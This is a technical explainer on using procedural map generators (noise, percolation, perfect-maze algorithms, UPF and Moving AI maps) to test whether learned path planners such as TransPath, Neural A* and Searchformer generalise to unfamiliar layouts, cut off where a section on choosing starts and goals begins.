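# Using procedural map generators to test whether learned path planners generalise

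## Learned path planners and unfamiliar maps

Path planning means finding a route from a start to a goal through a space with obstacles. Robots, warehouse vehicles and video game characters all depend on it, and good algorithms have existed since the 1960s for the simplest case, a fixed and fully known map. A learned path planner is a neural network that takes a start, a goal, and a map or sensor readings, and outputs a path, the next move, or guidance for a search algorithm. Researchers train these networks because classical search can spend most of its time exploring dead ends, and because search algorithms cannot directly use some inputs, such as photographs or laser readings from a moving robot.

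A network that plans well on one kind of map may plan badly on another because it relies on a feature shared by all its training maps. Testing for this requires first establishing what the planners do, what counts as a correct answer, and what makes a map unfamiliar.

### Grids, costs and A* search

Most of the experiments use grids. *The 2k Neighborhoods for Grid Path Planning* (Rivera, Hernández and colleagues, 2020) defines a grid as a rectangle of cells, some of which are obstacles. On a four-neighbour grid, the agent can move one cell up, down, left or right. On an eight-neighbour grid, it can also move diagonally. A path is a sequence of neighbouring free cells from start to goal, and its cost is the sum of the costs of its moves, usually 1 for a straight move and √2 (about 1.41) for a diagonal one.

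Rules for diagonal moves differ enough between papers to spoil a comparison. Yonetani, Taniai and colleagues (2020), in *Path Planning using Neural A\* Search*, give a diagonal move a weight of 1, the same as a straight move. Ananikian, Drozdov and Yakovlev (2026), in *UPath*, allow any diagonal move into a free cell, so a path can pass between two obstacles that touch at a corner. The planner being tested and the algorithm that supplies the reference answer have to follow the same rules.

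The standard reference algorithm is A* (pronounced "A-star"), which dates from 1968. For each cell it reaches, A* records g, the length of the shortest path found so far from the start, and h, an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, called the heuristic. A* keeps a list of cells to explore. At each step, it removes the cell with the lowest f = g + h and adds that cell's free neighbours to the list, or updates them if it has found a shorter path to them. This step is called an expansion, and the number of expansions is the usual measure of search effort. The search ends when A* removes the goal from the list.

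Here is a small four-neighbour map. S is the start, G the goal, # an obstacle, and d an open cell that leads nowhere.

```
.  .  .  .  .
.  #  #  #  .
.  S  d  #  G
```

Take as heuristic the Manhattan distance, the number of columns plus the number of rows between a cell and the goal, ignoring obstacles.

| Step | Cell expanded | g | h | f | Added to the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | 0 | 3 | 3 | d (f = 3), bottom-left corner (f = 5) |
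| 2 | d | 1 | 2 | 3 | nothing |
| 3 | bottom-left corner | 1 | 4 | 5 | left end of middle row (f = 7) |
| 4 | left end of middle row | 2 | 5 | 7 | top-left corner (f = 9) |
| 5 | top-left corner | 3 | 6 | 9 | next cell in top row (f = 9) |

From there every cell along the top row and down the right-hand side has f = 9, and the search follows them to the goal, for a total path length of 9. The search expanded d unnecessarily because the Manhattan distance from d to the goal is two, while the real distance is ten. If the heuristic had been the true remaining distance, d would have had f = 1 + 10 = 11, and the search would have finished without expanding it. One wasted expansion hardly matters, but on a large map with deep pockets, wasted expansions can far outnumber useful ones.

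The octile distance is the counterpart of the Manhattan distance on eight-neighbour grids. It is √2 times the smaller of the column and row differences, plus the larger difference minus the smaller. For a goal seven columns and three rows away, it is 3√2 + 4, or about 8.24. Rivera and colleagues note that these distances equal the shortest-path costs on a grid without obstacles. Obstacles cannot shorten a path, so neither distance ever overestimates the cost, and A* returns a shortest path when its heuristic never overestimates.

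Weighted A* trades some path quality for speed. It ranks cells by g + w × h, with w at least 1, which pulls the search more strongly toward the goal. It usually expands fewer cells than A*, and the path it returns is at most w times as long as the shortest.

### The correction factor

A network can supply a better h by taking the obstacles into account. *TransPath* (Kirilenko, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2022) trains a network to predict a correction factor instead of the remaining cost. This factor is the obstacle-free distance from a cell to the goal divided by the true remaining cost, so it lies between 0 and 1. If a cell's octile distance to the goal is 10 and the obstacles force a route of cost 20, the factor is 0.5, and dividing 10 by 0.5 recovers 20, the estimate A* should use. A factor of 1 means that the obstacles cause no detour.

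Predicting too high a factor only makes the search do extra work, but predicting too low a factor can make A* pass over the cell in favour of a longer route. For this cell, a prediction of 0.8 gives an estimate of 12.5, which is below the true cost, while a prediction of 0.25 gives 40, which is above it. Dividing by the factor also magnifies errors where detours are long. When the factor is 0.5, an error of 0.05 changes the estimate from 20 to about 18 or 22. When the factor is 0.1, as it is for many cells in mazes, the same error changes the estimate from 100 to about 67 or 200.

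### What the planners output, and what survives a wrong prediction

In TransPath and similar planners, the network only guides a search. To train TransPath, Kirilenko and colleagues searched outward from the goal of each training map to find the true cost, and so the true correction factor, for every reachable cell. The network takes the obstacles and the goal as input and predicts a correction factor for each cell, which ordinary A* then uses to find a path. In Neural A*, by Yonetani and colleagues, the network instead assigns every cell a guidance cost, and the search looks for the path with the lowest total guidance cost. The guidance cost replaces the cost of moving and leaves the estimate of the remaining cost unchanged, so it is not strictly a heuristic, but it also steers the search away from unpromising cells.

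A bad prediction cannot make such a planner walk through a wall, because the search takes the obstacles from the map and generates only legal moves. On a finite grid, it also finds a path whenever one exists, because it searches every reachable cell before reporting failure. But a bad prediction can make the search do more work than plain A* and return a longer path than necessary. Weighted A* has a bound on path length because w is the same known number everywhere. Dividing by a predicted correction factor in effect gives each cell its own weight, and Kirilenko and colleagues offer no bound because nothing limits the network's error.

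They also built a version that does bound the path length, using an older method called focal search. It uses the octile distance to calculate f for each waiting cell, and the network chooses only among cells whose f is within a factor w of the lowest. A useless network then slows the search, but the path is still at most w times as long as the shortest.

All this assumes that the search has a correct obstacle map. Neural A* can also plan on photographs, where nobody has marked the passable cells. The search then avoids an obstacle only if the network has assigned its cells a high enough cost.

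Other planners skip the search and draw the whole path as an image. Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth*, trained networks that take a picture of a maze and label each pixel as on or off the shortest path. Some were recurrent, meaning that they apply the same block of layers repeatedly. The design does not guarantee that the pixels labelled as on the path will connect. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, show one network that left entire loops in its answer, another that omitted segments of the route, and a third that drew a valid path of length 11 where the shortest had length 8.

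Transformers, the networks behind language models, can write a path as text. *Beyond A\** (Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024), the Searchformer paper, turns each maze into a string of symbols and trains a transformer to continue it with the coordinates of a path. The result may be optimal, legal but too long, or invalid. Some of the models first write out the steps of an A\* search, but these steps are also predicted text. No search algorithm runs, so A\*'s guarantees don't apply. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) trains similar models on 30-by-30 grids and counts an answer as correct if every move leads from a free cell to an adjacent free cell and the last one ends at the goal. Schwarzschild and colleagues apply a stricter standard, requiring every pixel to match the shortest path, so success rates under the two are not comparable.

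A system can check that a path in either form is legal with almost no computation, and fall back on A* if the check fails. Confirming that the path is the shortest requires a search.

The last kind of planner never produces a path, so there is no route to inspect in advance. *Beyond Specialization* (Jestel, Bach and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with rewards, to turn sensor readings directly into motion. Ten times a second, the network receives 1,200 laser distances, the direction and distance of the goal, and the robot's velocity and last command, and it outputs forward, sideways and turning speeds. A run ends when the robot reaches the goal, hits something, or runs out of time after 51.2 seconds. One version also receives the next 2.5 metres of an A* path. That path is sound, but the robot can still hit a wall while following it.

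### Held-out and out-of-distribution tests

A map generator is an algorithm that turns random numbers and a few settings into a map. Its map distribution is the probability of each possible map at given settings. Two generators can produce exactly the same set of maps but have very different distributions. Ananikian and colleagues trained networks on 64-by-64 grids from such a pair. One generator leaves each cell free with probability 0.5. The other draws an obstacle density for the whole map and then blocks cells at that rate. Either could produce a completely empty map, but the chance is about 1 in 10^1233 at the fixed rate and about 1 in 2.8 million at the variable one. In practice, only the variable-rate generator produces nearly empty maps, and it does so regularly.

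A held-out test uses new maps from the same generator and settings as the training maps. It detects a network that has memorised its training maps. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran a held-out test for each of three maze sizes, with 50,000 mazes for training, 10,000 for testing, and no maze in both sets. An out-of-distribution test uses maps from a generator or settings not used in training. According to Ananikian and colleagues, most work on learned heuristics has assumed that training and test maps share a distribution.

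The same planner can score very differently on the two tests. The correction-factor version of TransPath found a shortest path on 85% of held-out tasks but on 11% of tasks from unfamiliar city, maze and game maps. Weighted A*, which learns nothing, fell from 41% to 8% on the same tasks, so part of TransPath's drop comes from the tasks being harder rather than the maps being unfamiliar.

### Layout regularities

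A layout regularity is a property shared by all or most training maps that a planner could come to rely on. The clearest example is the absence of loops. In a perfect maze, exactly one path joins any two open cells, so the maze can be solved by a simple procedure called dead-end filling. This procedure repeatedly blocks any open cell, other than the start or the goal, that has only one open neighbour, until no such cells are left.

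Dead-end filling always works in a perfect maze. The open cells form a tree, which is a connected network without loops, and any tree of two or more cells has at least two ends. Filling removes ends until only the start and the goal are left as ends. A tree with only two ends is a single line, which is the solution. On the small map above, the procedure blocks d and leaves the nine-move route.

Now open the obstacle directly above d:

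```
.  .  .  .  .
.  #  .  #  .
.  S  d  #  G
```

Cell d now connects to the top row, and there are two routes to the goal, one of seven moves and one of nine. Every open cell except G has at least two open neighbours. Dead-end filling therefore blocks nothing and returns all twelve open cells instead of a path. A* returns the seven-move route on the same map.

On perfect mazes, a planner that fills dead ends and a planner that searches get identical scores, so testing on more held-out mazes cannot distinguish them. A learned planner could be filling dead ends, since one of the recurrent networks that Knutson and colleagues examined gives nearly the same outputs as that method. Relying on the absence of loops is not a fault in itself, because dead-end filling is correct if every map the planner will ever meet is free of them.

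### Why use a generator

Nobody has a full list of what maps collected from cities or games have in common, so when a planner fails on a new collection, a tester may not be able to tell why. A generator removes much of that uncertainty. If the training mazes came from an algorithm that cannot produce loops, the tester knows that the planner was never trained on one, and can then add loops while keeping the rest of the procedure the same. Knutson and colleagues do this with a percolation setting, the probability that the generator opens each remaining wall of a perfect maze, which has no loops. Each opened wall creates a loop, and a setting of 0 leaves the maze perfect.

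A less controlled approach is to test the planner on maps from a different generator. Valmeekam and colleagues train one model on loop-free mazes and test it on other maps, including cave-like ones that a random walk has dug out of solid wall. These differ from the mazes in loops, open chambers and corridor length all at once. Success on them is therefore evidence of broader generalisation than success on mazes with a few extra loops, but a failure is harder to trace to a cause.

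Even the narrow change of opening one cell in the small map added a loop, removed a dead end and cut the shortest path from nine moves to seven. Before attributing a failure to loops, a tester has to check that path length and the number of dead ends do not explain it equally well.

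## How map generators work and what structure they control

A map generator's procedure and settings fix some properties of every map, and the rest vary randomly. For example, a depth-first maze generator never produces a loop, but its corridors turn in different places each time. To trace a planner's failure to loops, density or corridor width, a tester has to know which of these the generator fixes, and the generator's name often doesn't make that clear.

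### Independent random cells

The simplest generator decides each cell separately:

```
for each cell:
    draw a random number between 0 and 1
    block the cell if the number is below d
```

Any arrangement of obstacles can occur, but the density hardly varies. On a 64-by-64 grid with d = 0.5, the number of open cells averages 2,048 with a standard deviation of 32, so about 95% of maps are between 48.4% and 51.6% open. *Benchmarks for Grid-Based Pathfinding* (Sturtevant, 2012) removes this variation by blocking exactly the chosen percentage of cells. The paper describes the Moving AI collection, a public set of maps that many path-planning papers use.

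Other generators draw a new density for each map. The Searchformer generator, as Valmeekam and colleagues describe it, picks a wall density between 30% and 50%. The variable-rate generator of Ananikian and colleagues draws the share of blocked cells from a Beta(2,2) distribution, whose probability density at a share t is 6t(1 − t). The most likely share is half, and shares near 0 or 1 are rare. The average share is the same as for half-open noise, but the standard deviation across maps is 0.22 instead of 0.008.

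### When open cells join up

Whether random open cells connect into one region depends on their density and on the rules for moving. Physicists study this as percolation. On an infinite grid where each cell is open with the same probability, an endless connected region forms only if that probability is above a threshold. Malarz and Galam, in *Square lattice site percolation at increasing ranges of neighbor interactions*, simulated grids of up to 1,000 by 1,000 cells and put the threshold at 0.592 for four-neighbour contact and 0.407 for eight-neighbour contact. *Square lattice site percolation thresholds for complex neighbourhoods* quotes a more precise estimate of 0.592746 for four neighbours.

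The two thresholds add up to one, for a reason that *Percolation and critical O(n) loop configurations* (2009) explains for a general class of grids. In any rectangular map, either a four-neighbour path of open cells crosses from left to right, or a chain of blocked cells, each touching the next at a side or a corner, crosses from top to bottom. Both cannot happen, because cells that touch only at a corner still block an agent that cannot move diagonally. Four-neighbour paths of open cells therefore disappear at the same density at which eight-neighbour chains of blocked cells appear. If 0.593 of the cells are open at that point, 0.407 are blocked.

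Noise maps with half their cells open lie between the two thresholds, 0.407 and 0.593. Most of their open cells form one large region if the agent can move diagonally past corners, but break into fragments if it can only move straight. When a map's open share is drawn from a Beta(2,2) distribution, the probability that it is below t is 3t² − 2t³, which is 0.36 at t = 0.407 and 0.64 at t = 0.593.

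| Rule for moving | Threshold (open share) | Half-open noise | Beta(2,2) maps below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four neighbours | 0.593 | fragmented | 64% |
| Eight neighbours, corner-cutting allowed | 0.407 | mostly connected | 36% |
| Eight neighbours, no corner-cutting | 0.593 | fragmented | 64% |

The last row follows from the rule Sturtevant uses, which allows a diagonal move only if both straight moves beside it are possible. Two straight moves can then replace any diagonal one, so diagonal moves shorten paths without making any new cells reachable. Changing only the corner rule moves more than a quarter of the Beta(2,2) maps across the threshold.

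The Moving AI random maps fit this prediction. They measure 512 by 512 cells, and Sturtevant keeps only the largest connected region of each. On average, that region contains 95% of the open cells when 35% of cells are blocked, and 61% when 40% are blocked, which is just above the threshold. Sturtevant made no maps with 45% or more blocked, because their connected regions are all very small. Routes also become more winding near the threshold. On tasks with a shortest path of about 510, the average correction factor at the start cell is 0.76 on the 35% maps and 0.46 on the 40% maps, so a small change in density can make the tasks much harder.

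These thresholds are for infinite grids. Malarz and Galam found that the change from fragmented to connected becomes sharper as the grid grows. On a 64-by-64 map the change is therefore gradual, and maps with the same density near the threshold will differ in how connected they are. For densities in that range, the tester has to measure each map's connected share instead of taking it from the table.

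Rejecting bad maps also changes the distribution. If the Searchformer generator draws wall densities uniformly, about 46% of its draws exceed 40.7%, the density above which four-neighbour maps fragment. The generator discards tasks that are unsolvable or too easy and draws again, so the wall densities of the maps it keeps may not follow the distribution it draws from.

### Random shapes

Filling each cell independently produces speckled maps with few large obstacles. Placing whole shapes lets a generator control obstacle size. The block generator in PathBench, a testing platform introduced in *PathBench* (Toma, Hsueh and colleagues, 2021), places one to six blocks of random size and fills 10% to 30% of the map. PathBench's house generator draws walls that divide the map into rooms, with a minimum room size of 8 to 15 cells and a maximum of 35 to 45. Neither generator is described as ensuring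 that every open cell is reachable. In *Systematic Comparison of Path Planning Algorithms using PathBench* (Hsueh, Toma and colleagues, 2022), A* failed on 0.6% of 3,000 maps from PathBench's generators because no path existed.

Jestel and colleagues avoid this problem in their "sparse" generator, which scatters circles and polygons but keeps them far enough apart for the robot to pass between them.

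Generators can also combine shapes with noise. The third training set of Ananikian and colleagues combines circles, squares and crosses of at least ten cells each with Beta(2,2) noise through a logical AND. Taken literally, this blocks a cell only if it lies inside a shape and the noise also blocks it, so the shapes have holes and everything outside them is open. If open cells are stored as 1 and obstacles as 0, however, the same AND produces solid shapes on a noisy background. The two versions have very different obstacle densities, so anyone rebuilding the generator should compare its output with the published pictures.

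### Smoothed noise and Perlin noise

Another way to get larger obstacles is to start with independent cells and let each cell follow the majority around it:

```
fill the grid with independent random cells
repeat twice:
    for each cell, count the blocked cells in the 3-by-3 square around it
    in the new grid, block the cell if the count is 5 or more
    otherwise open it
```

Isolated obstacles vanish, small holes fill in, and rounded blobs remain. Smoothing also exaggerates any imbalance in the starting noise. Noise that is half blocked stays half blocked on average, but if 40% of cells start blocked, one pass cuts the blocked share to 27%, which is the chance that at least five of nine cells are blocked.

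This procedure is one of the ten map sources in Universal Pathfinding (UPF), the test set of 20,000 tasks that Ananikian and colleagues built. They call it "Perlin", but it is not Perlin noise. Perlin noise places a coarse lattice over the map and gives each lattice point a random direction. It then calculates a height for every cell by blending contributions from the four surrounding lattice points, so the heights rise and fall smoothly. Blocking every cell above a chosen height turns the heights into a map.

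The difference affects obstacle size. After the two smoothing passes in UPF's version, a cell depends only on the 5-by-5 square of starting noise around it, so cells five or more columns apart are independent. UPF's version has no setting for feature size. In Perlin noise, the lattice spacing sets the size of the features, and a hill can cover a third of the map. IR-SIM's *Configure grid map environment*, part of a robot simulator's documentation, describes a Perlin generator with settings for complexity, fill, fractal detail and attenuation. Good results on UPF's version are evidence about maps with small blobs, and a tester interested in broad open areas and large obstacles would need actual Perlin noise.

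### Perfect mazes

Most maze generators start from a square lattice of maze cells with a wall between each pair of neighbours, then open some of the walls. To draw the maze on an ordinary grid, the generator gives each wall its own grid cell, so a maze with n maze cells per side has 2n − 1 grid cells per side. A perfect maze connects all n² maze cells without loops, which takes exactly n² − 1 openings, so it has 2n² − 1 open grid cells whichever algorithm made it.

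The mazes of Valmeekam and colleagues have 15 by 15 maze cells in a 30 by 30 grid, and each has 449 open cells out of 900. The Moving AI mazes with one-cell corridors have 131,071 open cells, exactly what the formula 2n² − 1 gives for n = 256. Both kinds of map are almost exactly half open. Density alone is a poor guide to layout, because half-open noise breaks into disconnected fragments under four-neighbour moves, while a maze of the same density is fully connected.

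Descriptions can get the lattice size wrong. *Performative Thinking?* (Palod, Stechly and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team using the same set of maze algorithms, describes its mazes as drawn from a 30-by-30 graph. With walls, such a maze would need a 59-by-59 grid, so the 15-by-15 description is the one that fits a 30-by-30 map.

Depth-first search, also called the recursive backtracker, digs one corridor for as long as it can:

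```
mark a random cell as visited and stand on it
repeat until every cell is visited:
    if the current cell has unvisited neighbours:
        pick one at random, open the wall to it and move there
        mark it as visited
    otherwise go back one cell along the route
```

Prim's algorithm, in its usual maze version, grows outward from all sides of the existing maze:

```
mark one cell as visited and put its walls on a list
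repeat until the list is empty:
    take a random wall off the list
    if only one of the two cells beside it is visited:
        open the wall, mark the other cell as visited
        add the walls of that cell to the list
```

Kruskal's algorithm has no starting point. It joins separate pieces all over the map:

```
for each wall, in random order:
    open it if no route yet connects the cells on its two sides
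```

Wilson's algorithm adds whole random walks:

```
put one random cell in the maze
repeat until every cell is in the maze:
    start a random walk from a cell outside the maze
    if the walk meets its own route, erase the loop it has made
    when the walk reaches the maze, open the walls along its route
    add the cells on the route to the maze
```

Prim's, Kruskal's and Wilson's algorithms can produce any perfect maze on the lattice, but with different probabilities. Depth-first search can never produce some of them, such as a comb of four or more parallel corridors hanging from one row, because at the end of one corridor it would break through into the next instead of going back. Wilson's algorithm makes every perfect maze equally likely, so it is a useful reference for measuring the bias of the others. Depth-first search favours long corridors with few branches, because it leaves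 a corridor only when it gets stuck. Prim's and Kruskal's algorithms favour short branches. *Maze Creation*, a set of University of Illinois course notes, explains why algorithms of this type do so. The first route to connect two points is the only one the maze will ever have, and a short route is usually completed first because it takes fewer steps.

Maze algorithms differ widely in how many dead ends they produce and how long their routes are. According to O'Reilly's *Dead Ends*, an excerpt from the book *Mazes for Programmers*, about 30% of the cells in a Wilson maze are dead ends. A version of Prim's algorithm produces about one and a half times as many, and depth-first search produces significantly fewer. According to O'Reilly's *Longest Path*, from the same book, the longest route passes through half of all cells on average in depth-first mazes, but less than 10% in mazes made with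 a simplified version of Prim's. A planner trained on Wilson mazes and tested on depth-first mazes has to find much longer routes in the test, although neither kind of maze contains loops.

Some generators mix these methods. The Moving AI mazes grow from the centre by extending the current corridor, with a 3% chance of switching to a different one. A 0% chance would be close to depth-first search, and a high chance would produce many more branches. *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2023) removes the branches that depth-first search leaves by using "forkless" mazes, in which no cell has more than two connections. A planner in these mazes can face a choice of direction only at the first step.

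### Adding loops

The same percolation setting adds more loops to a larger maze. An n-by-n lattice has 2n(n − 1) walls between neighbours, and a perfect maze opens n² − 1 of them, which leaves (n − 1)² closed. If the generator opens each remaining wall with probability p, it adds p(n − 1)² loops on average.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues generate depth-first mazes, some of them 6 by 6, and remove each remaining wall with probability p = 0.1. A 6-by-6 maze has 25 remaining walls, so it gains 2.5 loops on average, but about 7% of such mazes (0.9²⁵) gain none and are still perfect. On a 15-by-15 lattice the same setting adds almost 20 loops on average, and a maze without any is very unlikely. Because the same setting can produce different numbers of loops, a tester comparing maze sizes should count the loops in each maze. Jestel and colleagues start from Prim's algorithm and use a similar setting,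 a wall removal rate, along with settings for corridor width and wall thickness.

### Counting dead ends and loops in two small mazes

Here are two mazes on a 4-by-4 lattice, each drawn on a 7-by-7 grid, with x marking a dead end. Depth-first search, starting in the top-left corner, can produce this one:

```
x  .  .  .  .  #  x
#  #  #  #  .  #  .
.  .  .  .  .  #  .
.  #  #  #  #  #  .
.  .  .  #  .  .  .
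#  #  .  #  .  #  .
x  .  .  .  .  #  x
```

The search went through ten maze cells before getting stuck in the bottom-left corner. It backed up one cell and continued to the top-right corner, where it got stuck again. It then backed up two cells to reach the last unvisited cell, at the bottom right.

Prim's algorithm, starting from the same corner, can produce this one:

```
.  .  .  .  .  .  x
.  #  .  #  #  #  #
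.  #  .  .  .  .  x
.  #  .  #  .  #  #
.  #  .  #  .  .  x
.  #  .  #  .  #  #
x  #  x  #  .  .  x
```

Both mazes have 16 maze cells, 15 openings and 31 open grid cells. The number of loops in a connected maze equals openings minus maze cells, plus one, which is 0 for both. The depth-first maze has four dead ends and a longest route of 14 maze cells, while the Prim maze has six dead ends and a longest route of 10. These differences are in the direction expected from the O'Reilly figures, though two examples can't prove anything about averages.

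Opening one more wall in the Prim maze adds a loop, but it can also remove dead ends. The wall in the right-hand column, second row, separates two dead ends, so opening it reduces the number of dead ends from six to four. Opening the wall two columns to its left leaves all six. A tester who wants to add loops without removing dead ends can choose walls like the second one.

### What UPF's "Prim" does

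UPF also has a generator called "Prim Maze". As Ananikian and colleagues describe it, the procedure works on single grid cells instead of the walls of a lattice:

```
block every cell, then open one and list its blocked neighbours
repeat until the list is empty:
    take a cell off the list
    if exactly one of its neighbours is open:
        open it and add its blocked neighbours to the list
```

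The textbook version reserves places for maze cells on a lattice and guarantees that corridors reach all of them. UPF's version has no lattice, so corridors can turn at any cell and the number of open cells varies from map to map. The description doesn't specify whether the procedure takes a random cell off the list or the most recent one, or whether a cell has four neighbours or eight. Taking the most recent cell makes the procedure behave more like depth-first search.

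The choice of neighbours decides whether the maps have loops. Suppose that it means four. Each new cell then touches exactly one open cell along a side, so the map has no loops for an agent that moves in four directions. But UPF tasks allow eight directions and corner-cutting. Here is a map that the procedure can produce:

```
.  .  .  .
.  #  #  .
.  a  #  .
.  #  b  .
```

With four-neighbour moves, the only path from a to b goes around the top and takes ten moves. UPF's rules also allow a single diagonal move from a to b, which closes a loop. This cannot happen in a textbook maze, because the grid cells between four maze cells are always blocked and keep neighbouring corridors apart. Diagonal moves there only shorten the path at bends. If the procedure instead checks all eight neighbours before opening a cell, UPF's mazes have no loops under either set of rules.

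Even textbook descriptions of Prim's algorithm differ. If the program gives each wall a random weight at the start and always opens the lowest-weight wall available, the mazes have the same distribution as those from Kruskal's algorithm. A paper that reports "Prim mazes" without code or pseudocode has not fully specified its map distribution.

### Recursive division

Recursive division starts with an open area and adds walls. The textbook version divides the area with a straight wall, leaves a one-cell gap in it, and repeats this on each side until the chambers are one cell wide. Each new wall leaves exactly one connection between its two sides, so the result is a perfect maze, recognisable by its long straight walls.

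UPF's version alternates horizontal and vertical walls, but it makes the gaps by opening each wall cell with probability 0.2. A wall of 20 cells gets four gaps on average, and each gap after the first can create a loop, which the textbook version never has. A wall of five cells has a 33% chance of getting no gap, which can leave a chamber sealed.

### Caves, corridor networks, tiles and layers

The random walk that digs the caves of Valmeekam and colleagues is called Drunkard's Walk:

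```
block every cell and choose a starting cell
repeat until the chosen share of cells is open:
    open the current cell
    move one cell in a random direction
```

A random-walk generator always produces a connected map, because the walk moves only between adjacent cells. The user sets the share of open cells, and everything else is random. The walk often returns to where it has been, which creates wide chambers and loops, but no setting controls either.

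The "graph" generator of Jestel and colleagues controls connections more directly. It scatters random points, removes a fraction of them, and links neighbouring points among those that remain. It keeps a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points, so every point is reachable. It then removes some of the other links and widens those that remain into corridors. The more links it removes, the fewer loops the map has, down to none if only the tree is left. The corridors meet at irregular angles, unlike those in a lattice maze.

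Wave Function Collapse builds a map from small tiles, with a list of which tiles may sit next to each other. Every position can hold any tile at first. The algorithm picks a position with few remaining options, chooses one of its tiles at random, removes the tiles that no longer fit from the positions around it, and repeats. If a position has no options left, the algorithm backs up or starts again. The tile list guarantees that neighbouring tiles fit together, but not that the whole map is connected. Jestel and colleagues therefore keep only the largest connected area as navigable space. They use four tile sets, named obstacle, labyrinth, warehouse and cavern, so knowing that a planner was trained on Wave Function Collapse maps is of little use without knowing which tile sets they were built from.

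UPF's "Masked Pyramid" is the least random generator. It draws 15 concentric layers that are solid except at the corners, where each layer has four cells that may be open or blocked. One of the four is blocked with probability 0.25, two with probability 0.5, and three with probability 0.25, so every layer has between one and three gaps. Each layer has 14 possible arrangements, which gives 14¹⁵ possible maps, or about 10¹⁷, but the maps differ only in 60 of their 4,096 cells. A planner could therefore memorise most of the layout even if it never saw the same map twice. Another UPF generator mirrors one quarter of the map into the other three, which raises the similar question of whether a planner has learned to rely on the symmetry.

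### Ready-made maps and their statistics

A tester can also download generated maps from Sturtevant's collection on the Moving AI web page, which has 70 random maps, 60 mazes and 40 room maps, with ten maps for each setting. To make a room map, the generator fills the grid with square rooms and opens a door between each adjacent pair with probability 0.8. The collection also contains maps from four video games, and both PathBench papers import some of these along with city maps.

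Sturtevant measured several structural statistics on the collection. One, dimension, describes how quickly the number of reachable cells grows with distance from a random cell. It is close to 0 if the search can only follow corridors and close to 1 if it can spread in all directions. Another measures bottlenecks by counting the cells at distance 10 from a random cell that shortest paths to distance 40 pass through. A low count means that most routes share a bottleneck. The correction factors in the table are averages at the start cell, for tasks with a shortest path of about 510.

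| Map set (512 by 512) | Open cells | Longest shortest path | Dimension | Bottleneck count | Correction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 10% blocked | 235,903 | 767 | 1.13 | 16.9 | 0.99 |
| Random, 40% blocked | 96,365 | 1,585 | 0.09 | 2.4 | 0.46 |
| Rooms of 8 by 8 | 206,792 | 892 | 0.78 | 5.3 | 0.86 |
| Rooms of 64 by 64 | 249,352 | 931 | 0.81 | 30.0 | 0.77 |
| Mazes, corridor width 1 | 131,071 | 7,576 | 0.01 | 1.8 | 0.18 |
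| Mazes, corridor width 32 | 253,819 | 2,666 | 0.03 | 22.9 | 0.49 |

The same procedure can produce very different maps at different settings. By these measures, random maps with 40% of cells blocked are closer to mazes than to random maps with 10% blocked. The mazes with wide corridors have almost as many open cells as an empty map, yet their dimension is near 0. Their bottleneck count is high only because a radius of 10 cells fits inside a corridor 32 cells wide. The count drops to 2.8 at a radius of 40 cells.

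### Checks to run on any generator

The surest way to find out what a generator does is to generate a few thousand maps and measure them. The tester should take the same measurements on the training and test maps after all filtering, because filtering can change every measured property.

Density should be reported with a histogram as well as an average, because half-open noise and Beta(2,2) noise both average 50% open and their densities differ only in spread. Filling in unreachable areas also changes density. The Moving AI maps with 40% of cells blocked are 37% open, rather than 60%, after Sturtevant removed everything outside the largest connected region.

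To check connectivity, the tester can start from an open cell, mark every cell reachable from it as one region, and repeat from an unmarked open cell until none are left. A useful measure of connectivity is the share of open cells in the largest region. The check must use the planner's rules for diagonal moves, or it can count one region where those rules would give dozens.

Loops are harder to count on maps with open areas. The formula for mazes, openings minus cells plus one, counts every open 2-by-2 square as a loop, so an empty room appears to have hundreds. Counting islands of obstacles avoids this. The agent can walk around any group of blocked cells that does not touch the edge of the map, so each such group adds one loop. For four-neighbour moves, blocked cells belong to the same group if they touch at a side or a corner. For eight-neighbour moves with corner-cutting, they must share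 a side. On the small map with a and b, the first rule gives no islands and the second gives one, which matches the routes available.

O'Reilly's *Counting Dead Ends* gives a few lines of code that list the dead ends in a maze. The percentage of dead ends depends on whether the tester divides by maze cells or by open grid cells. The depth-first maze above has four dead ends, which is 25% of its 16 maze cells but 13% of its 31 open grid cells. The 30% figure for Wilson mazes is a share of maze cells, so on a map where walls take up grid cells, it corresponds to about 15% of the open cells.

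Corridor width is easy to change by accident. Enlarging a map widens its corridors, doors and walls together. Sturtevant points out that a map with 16-by-16 rooms differs from an enlarged map with 8-by-8 rooms, because the walls and doors in the 16-by-16 map are still one cell wide. A simple measure of width at an open cell is the side of the largest open square that contains it. For robots, the width should be compared with the size of the robot. Jestel and colleagues use a robot measuring 0.32 by 0.24 metres, and the default gap in their maps ranges from 0.5 to 1.25 metres. For the graph generator, they raised the minimum to 0.7 metres so that A* would have enough free cells to plan on. Their mazes can therefore have narrower corridors than their graph maps, and width may explain part of any difference in results between the two.

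Duplicates matter most on small lattices. A 4-by-4 lattice has only 100,352 perfect mazes. If a tester draws 50,000 training mazes with Wilson's algorithm, there is a 39% chance that a new maze is one of them, so a held-out test without a duplicate check would partly measure memorisation. A 6-by-6 lattice has more than 30 trillion mazes, so repeats are rare. Algorithms that favour some mazes over others produce more repeats than Wilson's. The duplicate check should also compare rotated and mirrored copies. The tester should record the random seed of every map, because some generators, such as IR-SIM's Perlin generator, make a new random map on each run if the user leaves the seed out.

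Maps can all be different and still share most of their cells, as in the Masked Pyramid. Calculating how often each cell is blocked across all maps shows this overlap. In mazes drawn on a fixed lattice, about a quarter of the grid cells are always open and about a quarter are always blocked. Valmeekam and colleagues reduce this regularity by randomly placing the lattice at one of two positions in the grid. The obstacle-free maps of Palod and colleagues are the extreme case. They all have the same four layers of wall around an empty interior, and only the start and the goal change.

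## Choosing starts, goals and comparable difficulty

A planning task needs a start and a goal as well as a map. The rule for choosing them affects path lengths, which maps appear most often, and what a planner can learn to rely on, so two test sets from the same generator can give different results if their rules differ.

### Drawing the two cells

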